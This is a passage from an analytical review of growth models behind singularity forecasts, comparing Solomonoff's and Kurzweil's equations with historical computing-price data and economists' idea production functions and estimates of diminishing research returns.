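Finite-time blow-up disappears when growth is measured on a scale with a maximum. In Moravec's model where V = −1/t, a test score of 1 − 1/V would rise at a constant rate from 0 to 100% over the final unit of time before V becomes infinite.

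In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply Osgood-type conditions to AI systems that improve themselves, and they fix a scale for capability to remove the ambiguity. They measure capability by how close a system's errors on a set of tasks are to the lowest error each task allows, using logarithms of the ratios. Once every error is at its minimum, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so capability can rise no further, and infinite capability is impossible by definition on this scale. They also claim that the exponent stays the same under any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual errors. That can't be right in general, since a rescaling that turns W into W^m changes the exponent.

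### Solomonoff's research community

Fourteen years before Moravec's first note, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had derived a blow-up from a model in which a research community buys computers to enlarge itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock once machines can solve problems about as well as people. Let C be the effective size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with C = 1 at the start. Let R be annual spending on machines, which stays constant. At R = 1 and the initial price of computing, one year's spending buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. The model is

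dC/dt = RV

d(ln V)/dt = AC

In the first equation, money buys machine researchers, and the same money buys more of them as computing power per dollar rises. In the second, a research community of constant size improves computing power per dollar at a constant percentage rate, and doubling the community doubles that rate. Solomonoff sets A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year, so that the original community doubles V every four years.

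Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dV/dC = AC/R. Since V and C both start at 1, this integrates to V = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting that back into the first equation gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

When C is large, the square dominates and the feedback exponent is 2. Osgood's integral is finite for any positive R.

| Spending R | Blow-up, recomputed | Blow-up, as printed in 1985 |
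|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | 11.0 years | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | 21.4 years | 21.51 years |

The printed dates, which Sandberg repeats in his review, are five to seven weeks too late, but this doesn't affect the argument. The budget matters surprisingly little, since cutting spending a hundredfold delays the singularity by only 17 years. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years to the delay, the time computing power per dollar takes to rise tenfold at the original pace.

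Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equivalent to a computer-science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million after forty years. Spending ten million a year would then give R = 0.1 and a blow-up after 11 years. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time, though he did not expect its growth to be literally infinite.

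Most of that growth comes at the very end. C is 1.9 after five years and 11.6 after ten, and it passes 100 only about six weeks before the blow-up. By then the price of computing would be halving every two weeks, which is hard to imagine with anything like today's chip factories. Solomonoff identified the falling price as the critical part of the model. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered.

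Unlike Kurzweil's spending model, this one accelerates on a constant budget. The acceleration depends on the assumption that a community of constant size improves V by the same percentage every year. If the community instead added the same amount to V every year, so that dV/dt = AC, there would be no blow-up, and both C and V would grow exponentially.

### The objection from infinity

Infinite knowledge seems impossible, which is why Kurzweil rejected feedback exponents above 1, though Sandberg describes him as doing so only tentatively.

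The economist Robert Solow makes a related argument about capital in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He imagines an economy that invests a fixed share of its output, where output is K^(1+h) and K is the capital stock. If h = 0.05, then 20% more capital yields slightly more than 21% more output. Economists might not be able to detect so small a departure from proportional returns. Yet if the economy invests a tenth of its output, and annual output initially about equals the capital stock, output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

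But if h is even slightly negative, investment alone cannot sustain growth forever. Solow thought it would take absurd luck for returns to be exactly proportional (h = 0), and he rejected theories of growth that depend on it.

However, the two cases differ less than the blow-up date suggests. In Solow's example, capital grows a thousandfold in 58 years, against 69 years with exactly proportional returns. Only very good data could distinguish the two cases while growth was under way.

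The objection also does not rule out all accelerating growth. Solow writes in his main text that capital becomes infinite in finite time whenever its growth rate rises with its size, but in a footnote he gives Osgood's test and mentions that some functions that curve upwards produce no blow-up. One of them, x(1 + ln x), gives double-exponential growth, so someone who accepts that infinity is impossible can still believe in that kind of growth.

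*On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (Hakenes and Irmen, 2005) sets out the argument for a = 1 that Sandberg recounts. The argument requires that knowledge not become infinite in finite time, and that it shrink towards zero in the infinite past without reaching zero at any definite date. A parabolic law that begins by growing at 7% a year fails the second requirement, because it implies that there was no knowledge 29 years earlier.

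The argument leads to a = 1 when knowledge is the only variable in the equation. Hakenes and Irmen then multiply the right-hand side by a power of an exponentially growing population. With a knowledge spillover (φ) of 1, the solution is a double exponential, the same formula that Kurzweil gets from growing spending. It never becomes infinite, but it fails the test on the past because knowledge approaches a positive level even as the population shrinks towards zero, so that, as they put it, "knowledge was around before man". Kurzweil's network equation has the same defect. Traced backwards from W = 1, it never falls below 1/e, or 37% of that level.

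Anyone who uses both conditions to exclude a blow-up must also exclude Kurzweil's double exponentials. With a growing population, the only paths that meet both conditions have φ below 1 and start from one exact level of knowledge. Hakenes and Irmen suspect that the standard equations are missing something. It seems at least as likely that the tests are too strict for one simple equation, as Sandberg objected. If a model need not hold forever, its blow-up shows only that it must fail by a certain date.

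Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, likewise describe singularities as idealisations that never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spinning down on a table, which in theory wobbles infinitely fast at a finite time but in practice stops. The change can come long before the singularity, so the singularity's date is not much use as a forecast. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity in world population at around 2052, although the population's growth rate had already peaked in 1970, about eighty years earlier.

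How closely the blow-up date approximates the time when growth reaches a real limit depends on the exponent a and on how far away the limit is. When a is above 1, growing by a factor F takes a fraction 1 − F^(1−a) of the time to blow-up. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues discuss cracks in aircraft wings, which grow faster as they get longer. A power law describes this growth well in many materials, and with an exponent above 1 it predicts an infinitely long crack at a finite time. Engineers use the law even though no wing is infinitely wide. If the exponent is 2, a one-millimetre crack crosses a one-metre wing after 99.9% of the time to blow-up, so the blow-up date is a very good estimate of when the wing will break. If the exponent is 1.1, the crack crosses the wing after only half of the time to blow-up.

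## Whether computing history shows a double exponential

Kurzweil supports the double exponential with data as well as algebra. In the 2001 essay he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from 1890 onwards. On a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, his points curved upwards.

### The fitted curve

With V again standing for calculations per second per dollar, the formula he fitted is

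log₁₀(1000V) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, the growth rate of V rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. The doubling time therefore halves every 57 years.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 years |
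| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches that number in late 2023, which matches his forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around that year.

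### The forecast against current chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, has estimated how much computing power a dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that merely switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't raise the result. The prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip module but not the server around it. In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations per second for $1,000. The curve gives 10¹⁷ for the same date, more than a thousand times as much. Chips at the end of 2025 were, by this measure, at the level the curve gives for 2016.

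More generous assumptions narrow the gap. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones halves it. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so $1,000 in 2000 dollars buys almost twice as many chips as $1,000 today. At the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, its TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar. With all three adjustments, the shortfall is still about a hundredfold.

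Kurzweil also said that his figures from 2000 onwards are based on the calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole remaining gap, because the chips in Epoch AI's data are built for neural networks and their prices should already reflect most of any saving.

The growth rate gives a cleaner test, because any fixed conversion between kinds of calculation cancels out. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3), whereas the curve requires a doubling time of 0.9 years. Between the first and last quarters of the data, the curve rises about eightfold, but the chips improved only 2.5-fold. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation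 took over sales. The later period taken alone would therefore nearly match the pace the curve requires.

In longer records, that pace looks temporary. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak performance per dollar grew by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. The 16-bit series rises faster partly because it uses 32-bit figures for chips made before 2016, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit operations. Over 18 years, growth of 41% a year multiplies V by about 470. Correcting for inflation would raise that to roughly 700, but the curve rises about 300,000-fold over the same period.

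Some of this shortfall comes from prices. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, launch prices doubled about every five years, while 16-bit performance per chip doubled every 1.43 years. A chip designer with little competition can raise prices, which lowers V even if its chips are improving. But performance per chip also grew more slowly than the curve, which doubled about once a year on average in this period.

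Broader measures also point to a slowdown. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) took account of new chip types and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Growth in the speed of ordinary processors had slowed earlier, according to *Economics after Moore's Law*, from more than 50% a year between 1985 and 2004 to a lower rate between 2004 and 2010. Chips had become too hot to run any faster, so designers began putting several processor cores on each one.

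An online essay, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, takes the opposite view. Using a version of Kurzweil's plot updated over the years, it finds that the trend has persisted "essentially unabated" from 1900 through 2023, and it rejects doubling times of two to three years as a guide to the future. But a thousandfold shortfall is easy to miss by eye on such a plot, because it takes up only three of the about 22 powers of ten that the curve covers from 1900 to 2025. That shortfall matters a great deal for Kurzweil's dates. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy his human brain's worth of 16-bit calculations in about 2039.

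### Six records of progress

A forecast can fail even if its formula described the past well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the most careful test of the historical claim in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). "Superexponential" means faster than exponential, which includes both double-exponential and hyperbolic growth. They used six data series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006. The series cover data storage, transmission and calculation, each measured both by physical performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

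Each series contains only records, meaning machines that no earlier machine had outperformed, which avoids the need to find every weaker device ever sold. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale and treated the deviations from the line as independent. Nagy and colleagues found instead that the trends were curved and that if one record lay above the trend, the next was likely to as well. Neighbouring records therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent records would. The new model accounts for this by including a correlation between errors that weakens as the time between records grows.

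Nagy and colleagues fitted solutions of the feedback equation, dx/dt = kx^a, with a performance measure x in place of knowledge. In all six series they could reject the plain exponential, a = 1, at a statistically significant level, always in favour of an exponent above 1. With such an exponent, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time falls linearly, by 0.69(a − 1) years every year. They judged the uncertainty of the singularity dates "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

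They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a piecewise exponential, which grows at one constant rate up to a break and at another after it. The date of the break is fitted to the data. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three reliably. The curves almost coincide over the historical period and diverge widely after it.

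So the study supports Kurzweil's double exponential over a plain exponential, but not over growth towards a singularity or an exponential whose rate changed once. Nagy and colleagues also warn that a curve that fits past data well may not predict anything.

### A break around the Second World War

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, attributes most of the acceleration to a single break. He assembled data on 253 devices, from manual arithmetic and the abacus to the computers of 2006, and estimated the cost of performing standard tasks on each. A statistical test put the most likely break in 1944, but could not clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones.

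The table converts his estimated rates into how long the cost of computing took to halve. The last column gives the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve around the middle of each period, or in 1900 for the first row.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Nordhaus: cost halves every | Kurzweil: V doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years | 4.1 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
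| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

This doesn't look much like a double exponential. Progress is negligible before World War II and fast right after it, then seems to slow for three decades before speeding up again in the mid-1980s. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown and left the question open.

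The two accounts disagree most about the early machines. Kurzweil says computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, a gain of about 10,000-fold, while Nordhaus's rates imply a gain of about twelvefold. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because Nordhaus found price and performance data he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 machines from before 1940, and estimates of the same machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. Yet much of the evidence for a shrinking doubling time comes from comparing these early years with later ones.

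The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), divided the same history into three exponentials, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Nagy and colleagues object to any such division, because someone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. That seems right, and a third trend may already have begun. The GPU doubling times of 2.0 to 2.5 years are about twice as long as those Nordhaus found for 1985 to 2006. The comparison is rough, since he measured performance on tasks and the GPU figures are theoretical peaks. But if the comparison holds, neither a hyperbola nor a double exponential fits, since both require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

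Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, slowing as it nears its limits until another takes over, so a slow decade need not end the long-run trend. The slow decade before 1985 was followed by a very fast one. This is a reason not to treat the GPU record as final, though the shortfall has now lasted for most of two decades.

### From the curve to its cause

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the double exponential did fit the twentieth century perfectly. It still wouldn't follow that knowledge had been speeding up its own production. Take Moravec's baseline again, in which people work without computers and each innovation raises V by the same percentage, but let innovations arrive in proportion to research input, R. Then

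d(ln V)/dt = cR

where c is a constant. If R grows exponentially, V grows double-exponentially without any feedback. To reproduce Kurzweil's fitted curve, R would have to rise only 3.4-fold over the century, which is slightly less than world population did. The research effort behind Moore's law in fact grew much faster than that, so this simple model predicts too much acceleration.

A single change in the rate of progress can produce the same appearance. If costs barely fell until 1944 and then halved every year and a half, a smooth curve fitted to the whole period would show the halving time shrinking continuously, although it had changed only once. During the war, vacuum tubes began to replace gears and relays in computers. Earlier knowledge of electronics made that possible, so there was feedback in a loose sense, but one switch does not show that progress speeds up continuously as knowledge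 accumulates.

The result also depends heavily on which series one plots, and choosing performance per dollar because it has kept improving biases the result towards continued growth. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber find that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in the early 2010s, while several related measures were not. Processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and the cost of two kinds of memory chip was falling more slowly than before. Hard-disk prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011 and stayed comparatively flat afterwards.

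Even measured speed depends on the choice of benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over the same 11 months. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. To cover his whole period, he had to link addition speeds for early machines to complex benchmarks for later ones. He checked the result by having a modern PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and its advantage over manual arithmetic was within about 15% of what the linked index implied. This check supports the index's estimate of total growth, but gives less support for the timing of the accelerations within the period.

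An appendix by Nagy and colleagues derives the hyperbola without any feedback from knowledge to the speed of research. In their model, an innovation is complete when the last of many independent requirements is in place, and its cost at any date depends on how surprising it would be to have it by then. If completion has a latest possible date, the surprise falls to zero on that date, cost falls with it, and performance becomes infinite.

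To separate these explanations, we would need a record of research input that matches the record of V. If rising effort caused the acceleration, the growth rate of V should follow R and level off when R does. If feedback caused it, the growth rate should rise even while R is constant. If a change of regime caused it, the growth rate should jump when a new technology arrives and be steady before and after. Because R and V have both risen for most of the past century, periods when research budgets stagnated or fell would be the most informative.

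Short periods are not enough to show whether computing follows a double exponential. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while the doubling time of performance per dollar fell from about twelve years to about one. The faster improvement came almost entirely from one new generation of chips, which Nvidia had begun designing well before most of that money arrived. The data are therefore weak evidence for Kurzweil's spending model, in which the growth rate is proportional to spending, even though they appear to fit it well.

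A more direct test would be to have engineers design the same chip with software and computers from different years, and record how many hours each version took. Researchers could also compare industries, since computer-aided design became essential in some much earlier than in others. If better computers speed up invention, progress should have accelerated first in the industries that adopted them first, after allowing for differences in research spending.

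## Idea production with diminishing returns

The history of computing prices shows how fast machines improved but not how many people it took to improve them. To separate the contribution of research effort from that of existing knowledge, economists use the idea production function:

dW/dt = δR^λW^φ

Here R is research input, such as the number of researchers or the cost of their work, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Economists often measure W by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

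The exponent λ gives the returns to research input. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce new ideas twice as fast. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) allows for lower values because researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ = 1/2, twice as many researchers produce new ideas only 41% faster.

The exponent φ, the knowledge spillover, measures how existing knowledge affects the rate at which a fixed number of researchers find new ideas. Earlier ideas can help, as calculus helped physicists, but they can also leave only harder problems to solve. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger, negative if the second is, and zero if they cancel.

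When φ is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of knowledge makes new ideas easier to find but percentage growth harder to sustain. Dividing the equation by W gives the percentage growth rate, δR^λW^(−β), where β = 1 − φ is the difficulty parameter. Suppose φ = 1/2 and knowledge has quadrupled. The same researchers now produce twice as many new ideas a year, but the stock is four times as large, so its percentage growth rate has halved. Economists who write that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean only that β is above zero.

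### Constant and growing research

If R is constant, so is δR^λ, and the equation reduces to dW/dt = kW^a with a = φ. W then grows polynomially for φ below 1, grows exponentially at φ = 1, and becomes infinite at a finite date for φ above 1. In the polynomial case, a growth rate that starts at g₀ falls to g₀/(1 + βg₀t) after t years, so it halves after 1/(βg₀) years.

Now let research grow exponentially at rate n, so that R = R₀e^(nt). For φ other than 1, collecting the W terms on one side and integrating gives

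W^β = W₀^β + (βδR₀^λ/(λn))(e^(λnt) − 1)

When φ is below 1, the exponential on the right eventually dwarfs everything else. W^β then grows at rate λn, so W itself grows at

λn/β = λn/(1 − φ)

This is plain exponential growth. Its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, but not on how many there are. If the number of researchers doubles once and then grows at its old rate, knowledge grows faster for a while, but its growth rate gradually returns to λn/β. The level of knowledge stays permanently higher than it would have been without the doubling.

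When φ = 1, integrating gives a logarithm instead of a power:

W = W₀ exp((δR₀^λ/(λn))(e^(λnt) − 1))

This is double-exponential growth. When φ is above 1, growth still becomes infinite at a finite date, but sooner than with constant research.

The table assumes that λ = 1, knowledge initially grows by 2% a year, and research grows by 4% a year. In the last column, research stays constant instead. All rates are continuous.

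| φ | Growth rate, year 50 | Growth rate, year 100 | Long run | Year 100, constant research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 7.6% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 30% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 15% | 109% | rises without limit | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | 22% | past blow-up | infinite in year 76 | 2.5% |

With φ = 0.9, growth speeds up for more than a century before it settles at 40% a year. An observer could easily mistake the first fifty years for a double exponential. The last row would not reach infinity until year 500 if research were constant.

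### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets both λ and φ to 1, which gives dW/dt = δRW and a growth rate of δR. With a constant number of researchers, knowledge grows exponentially forever. Romer knew that this result depended on φ = 1. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), he acknowledged that a growing stock of ideas might make discovery harder, but saw "no evidence from recent history" that it did.

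Kurzweil's second model, in which spending grows, is this equation with δ = c₁c₂ and n = c₄. R is spending on computation in Kurzweil's model and people in Romer's, but the algebra is the same. Romer's model therefore predicts double-exponential growth for any economy whose research effort keeps growing exponentially.

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that research employment had risen several-fold over the preceding decades, while productivity growth had not accelerated. Under Romer's equation, productivity growth should have risen several-fold too. Jones kept the equation but set φ below 1, so that a growing number of researchers could produce steady growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Researchers in the model produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast their number rises, and ultimately on population growth.

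Jones also objects to assuming an exponent of exactly 1 without a reason. The population equation in his own model has such an exponent, but he argues that it has a physical basis there, because cells and people reproduce in proportion to their number. He sees no comparable reason for it in the equation for ideas. His objection resembles Solow's complaint about exactly proportional returns to capital, and it seems to apply equally to Kurzweil's double exponential.

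An economy can grow at a constant rate without having settled at λn/β. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, from people moving into work that suited them better, and from a rising share of people in research. None of these trends can continue forever, so if Jones's calculation is right, growth could slow markedly.

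### How much more research does steady progress take?

Romer's equation could still hold if the extra researchers have spread out over more products. It predicts steady growth if each product has as many researchers as before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this by following individual products, and also examined data on firms and the whole US economy. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

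They measured research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the number of researchers. For most products they knew the research budget but not the number of researchers, so they divided the budget by the wage of skilled workers. Otherwise, a laboratory that raised its pay would appear to be doing more research. For chips, they added up the research spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers, including firms that have since declined or disappeared. They assumed that output grew at a constant 35% a year, the continuous rate that doubles it every two years.

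An 18-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 amounts to 6.8% a year, or a halving every ten years. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of companies and of output. The table shows some of the article's alternatives, as reproduced in lecture slides by Bui (2025), also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

| Output | Research counted | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Fall per year |
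|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Baseline | 18 | 6.8% |
| Chip density | Narrow definition | 8 | 4.8% |
| Chip density | Broad definition, conglomerates given less weight | 26 | 7.6% |
| Chip density | Intel only | 347 | 13.6% |
| Semiconductor productivity | Four definitions | 5 to 13 | 3.2% to 6.1% |
| Corn yield per acre | Seeds only | 52 | 9.9% |
| Corn yield per acre | Seeds and crop protection | 12 | 6.2% |
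| Cotton yield per acre | Seeds and crop protection | (rose) | −1.3% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | Publications | 8 | 6.8% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | Clinical trials | 23 | 10.1% |

Cotton is an exception, and productivity in cancer research as a whole rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade. If λ = 1, a fall in years gained per unit of research means that φ is negative on that scale, which is a stronger result than β being above zero.

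With λ = 1, research productivity is δW^(−β), which falls β times as fast as W grows, so the two rates give an estimate of β for the other products. For chips, dividing the 6.8% decline by the 35% growth gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bui reports that research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while total factor productivity grew by 1.5%, which gives a β of about 3.4. Jones rounds this to 3, so φ is about −2.

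These numbers mean that each doubling of chip density raises the research needed for the next doubling by about 15%, while each doubling of the whole economy's productivity raises it eight- to elevenfold. Research productivity can still fall faster in semiconductors, despite their much smaller β, because chip density doubled more than twenty times in the period covered. Bloom and colleagues use this to explain why companies kept increasing their spending on chip research, because the extra research still brought a lot of progress.

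The two values of β are not directly comparable, though, because β, like the feedback exponent, depends on the units. If engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip, which is the square root of the number on its surface, β for Moore's law would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Doubling transistor density is also a much smaller economic achievement than doubling what an economy can produce from the same labour and capital.

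With λ = 1, W^β equals a constant set by the initial stock plus a term proportional to cumulative research. At β = 3.4, an economy needs about ten times as much cumulative research to double its productivity. If annual research stopped growing, the economy's growth rate would halve in about 20 years, and the growth rate of chip density would halve in about 15.

The chip data are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's second model. If λ and φ were both 1, an 18-fold rise in research would have raised the growth of chip density from 35% to 630% a year, and by 2014 density would have been doubling every six weeks. Bloom and colleagues assume that density grows at a constant rate, so a modest acceleration would not appear in their data, but an 18-fold one would have been impossible to miss.

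### Why the estimates differ so much

The whole-economy φ of −2 assumes that λ = 1. When research and knowledge both grow at constant rates, λ times the growth rate of research must equal β times the growth rate of knowledge. The growth rates therefore determine only the ratio λ/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. If λ is 1/2, the economy's β is 1.7 and φ is −0.7. If λ is 1/4, φ is about +0.15. The same data could mean that old ideas make new ones harder to find, or that old ideas help a little but researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

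When research grows at a rate n set outside the model, knowing n and the ratio λ/β is enough to calculate the long-run growth rate of knowledge, which is nλ/β. Calculating how fast knowledge would grow with constant research requires β itself.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the comparison of two growth rates the naive method and expect only rough estimates from it. It works only if growth is steady. In the first table's row for φ = 0, where the true β is 1, dividing the growth rate of research by that of knowledge gives 2 at the start and 1.1 after fifty years. The alternatives are to fit λ and β separately by regression, or to build a model with random disturbances and find the parameter values that make the data most likely. Erdil and colleagues tried these methods on US productivity and several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish,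 whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A smooth equation does not predict such a jump, and a single jump can dominate the estimate when the data cover only a decade.

The data are often too weak for any method. Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should, at minimum, fit the record of progress better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research has no effect. They found that often no available measure meets this standard. If a data set can't show that research has any effect, we can hardly use it to determine whether φ is −2 or 0.5, though nobody concludes from this that research is useless.

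Published estimates do vary about as widely as this suggests. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D (2022)* lists earlier studies in which λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 and φ from 0.02 to 1.44. The highest φ, from a 2006 study by Abdih and Joutz, would produce a finite-time blow-up even with constant research. Erdil and colleagues also cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that pool many estimates. One found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strongly diminishing returns to research input. Together, these findings are nearly the reverse of the usual reading of Bloom and colleagues' result, which sets λ to 1 and attributes the whole decline to β. The reviews can be reconciled with that result only in part, because getting λ/β = 0.3 with a β of 0.2 would require a λ of 0.06, below any value in the list. Many of the earlier studies measured ideas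 by counting patents, so they may not be estimating the same φ.

### Mismeasured research and mismeasured progress

Some of the disagreement comes from R, because it is often unclear who should count as a researcher on a given problem. For computer chess, one could count only the people who write the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group starts from almost nothing and grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of λ/β. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not construct a matching record of research because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. Their cases are therefore the ones where such matching seemed possible, and these may not be typical.

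Dividing budgets by an average wage can also overstate the growth of research, because an expanding field may have to hire people with less talent for the work. Ekerdt and Wu (cited by both Erdil and colleagues and Fort and colleagues) argue that this lowers average research productivity as more people move into research, but that the decline is temporary. In the idea production function, the effect would resemble a λ below 1 until the share of people in research stopped rising.

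Progress is just as hard to measure. Total factor productivity is what remains of output after economists subtract the estimated contributions of labour and capital, so any error in those estimates also affects W. Erdil and colleagues cite China between 1978 and 2004, where one study found productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another data set implies roughly none, largely because the two use different figures for China's output in 1978.

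Bloom and colleagues have a good reply to the simplest form of this criticism, which Bui summarises. Research input in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of output would have had to double just as often. If statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, the true rate is higher but just as flat, so the conclusion still holds. Only an error that grows exponentially could reconcile Romer's equation with the data. The rejection of λ = φ = 1 is therefore much more secure than any particular value of φ.

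### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

In Fort and colleagues' data on US firms, real research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 with no lasting increase in the growth of sales per worker. But they doubt that a shortage of ideas is the reason. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from productivity growth, so anything that lowers growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues also object to fitting a separate β to each industry, which can match any record, because the original equation has only one β.

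They therefore measured ideas directly, by linking US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. So did two measures that allow for quality, one based on citations by other firms and one that counts only breakthrough patents. Among publicly traded companies, ordinary patents per dollar fell, as earlier studies had found, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

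Fort and colleagues also found that a given firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more by the 2010s. Patents and growth in sales per worker remained linked throughout, if anything more closely in later years. But the part of that growth not explained by firms' own patents, size, age and employment fell, particularly after 2002.

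This is strong evidence against the claim that a dollar of research now buys fewer inventions, but weaker evidence about β. In the idea production function with λ = 1, each unit of research produces δW^φ new ideas, so if patents per dollar are rising, φ is above 0. Romer's φ = 1 would require patents per dollar to rise as fast as the whole stock of ideas. If they rise more slowly, φ is between 0 and 1, and each new idea takes less research over time while sustaining the same percentage growth takes more. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "harder to find" refers to individual ideas or to percentage growth.

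Patents also leave out many ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates are not causal. Firms also benefit from one another's inventions. Fort and colleagues note that if those benefits have shrunk, growth would fall at many firms at once, and the fall would appear in the statistics as an effect of general conditions instead of ideas. This matters here because W in the growth equations is knowledge that everyone can use, and a patent that helps only its owner adds little to it.

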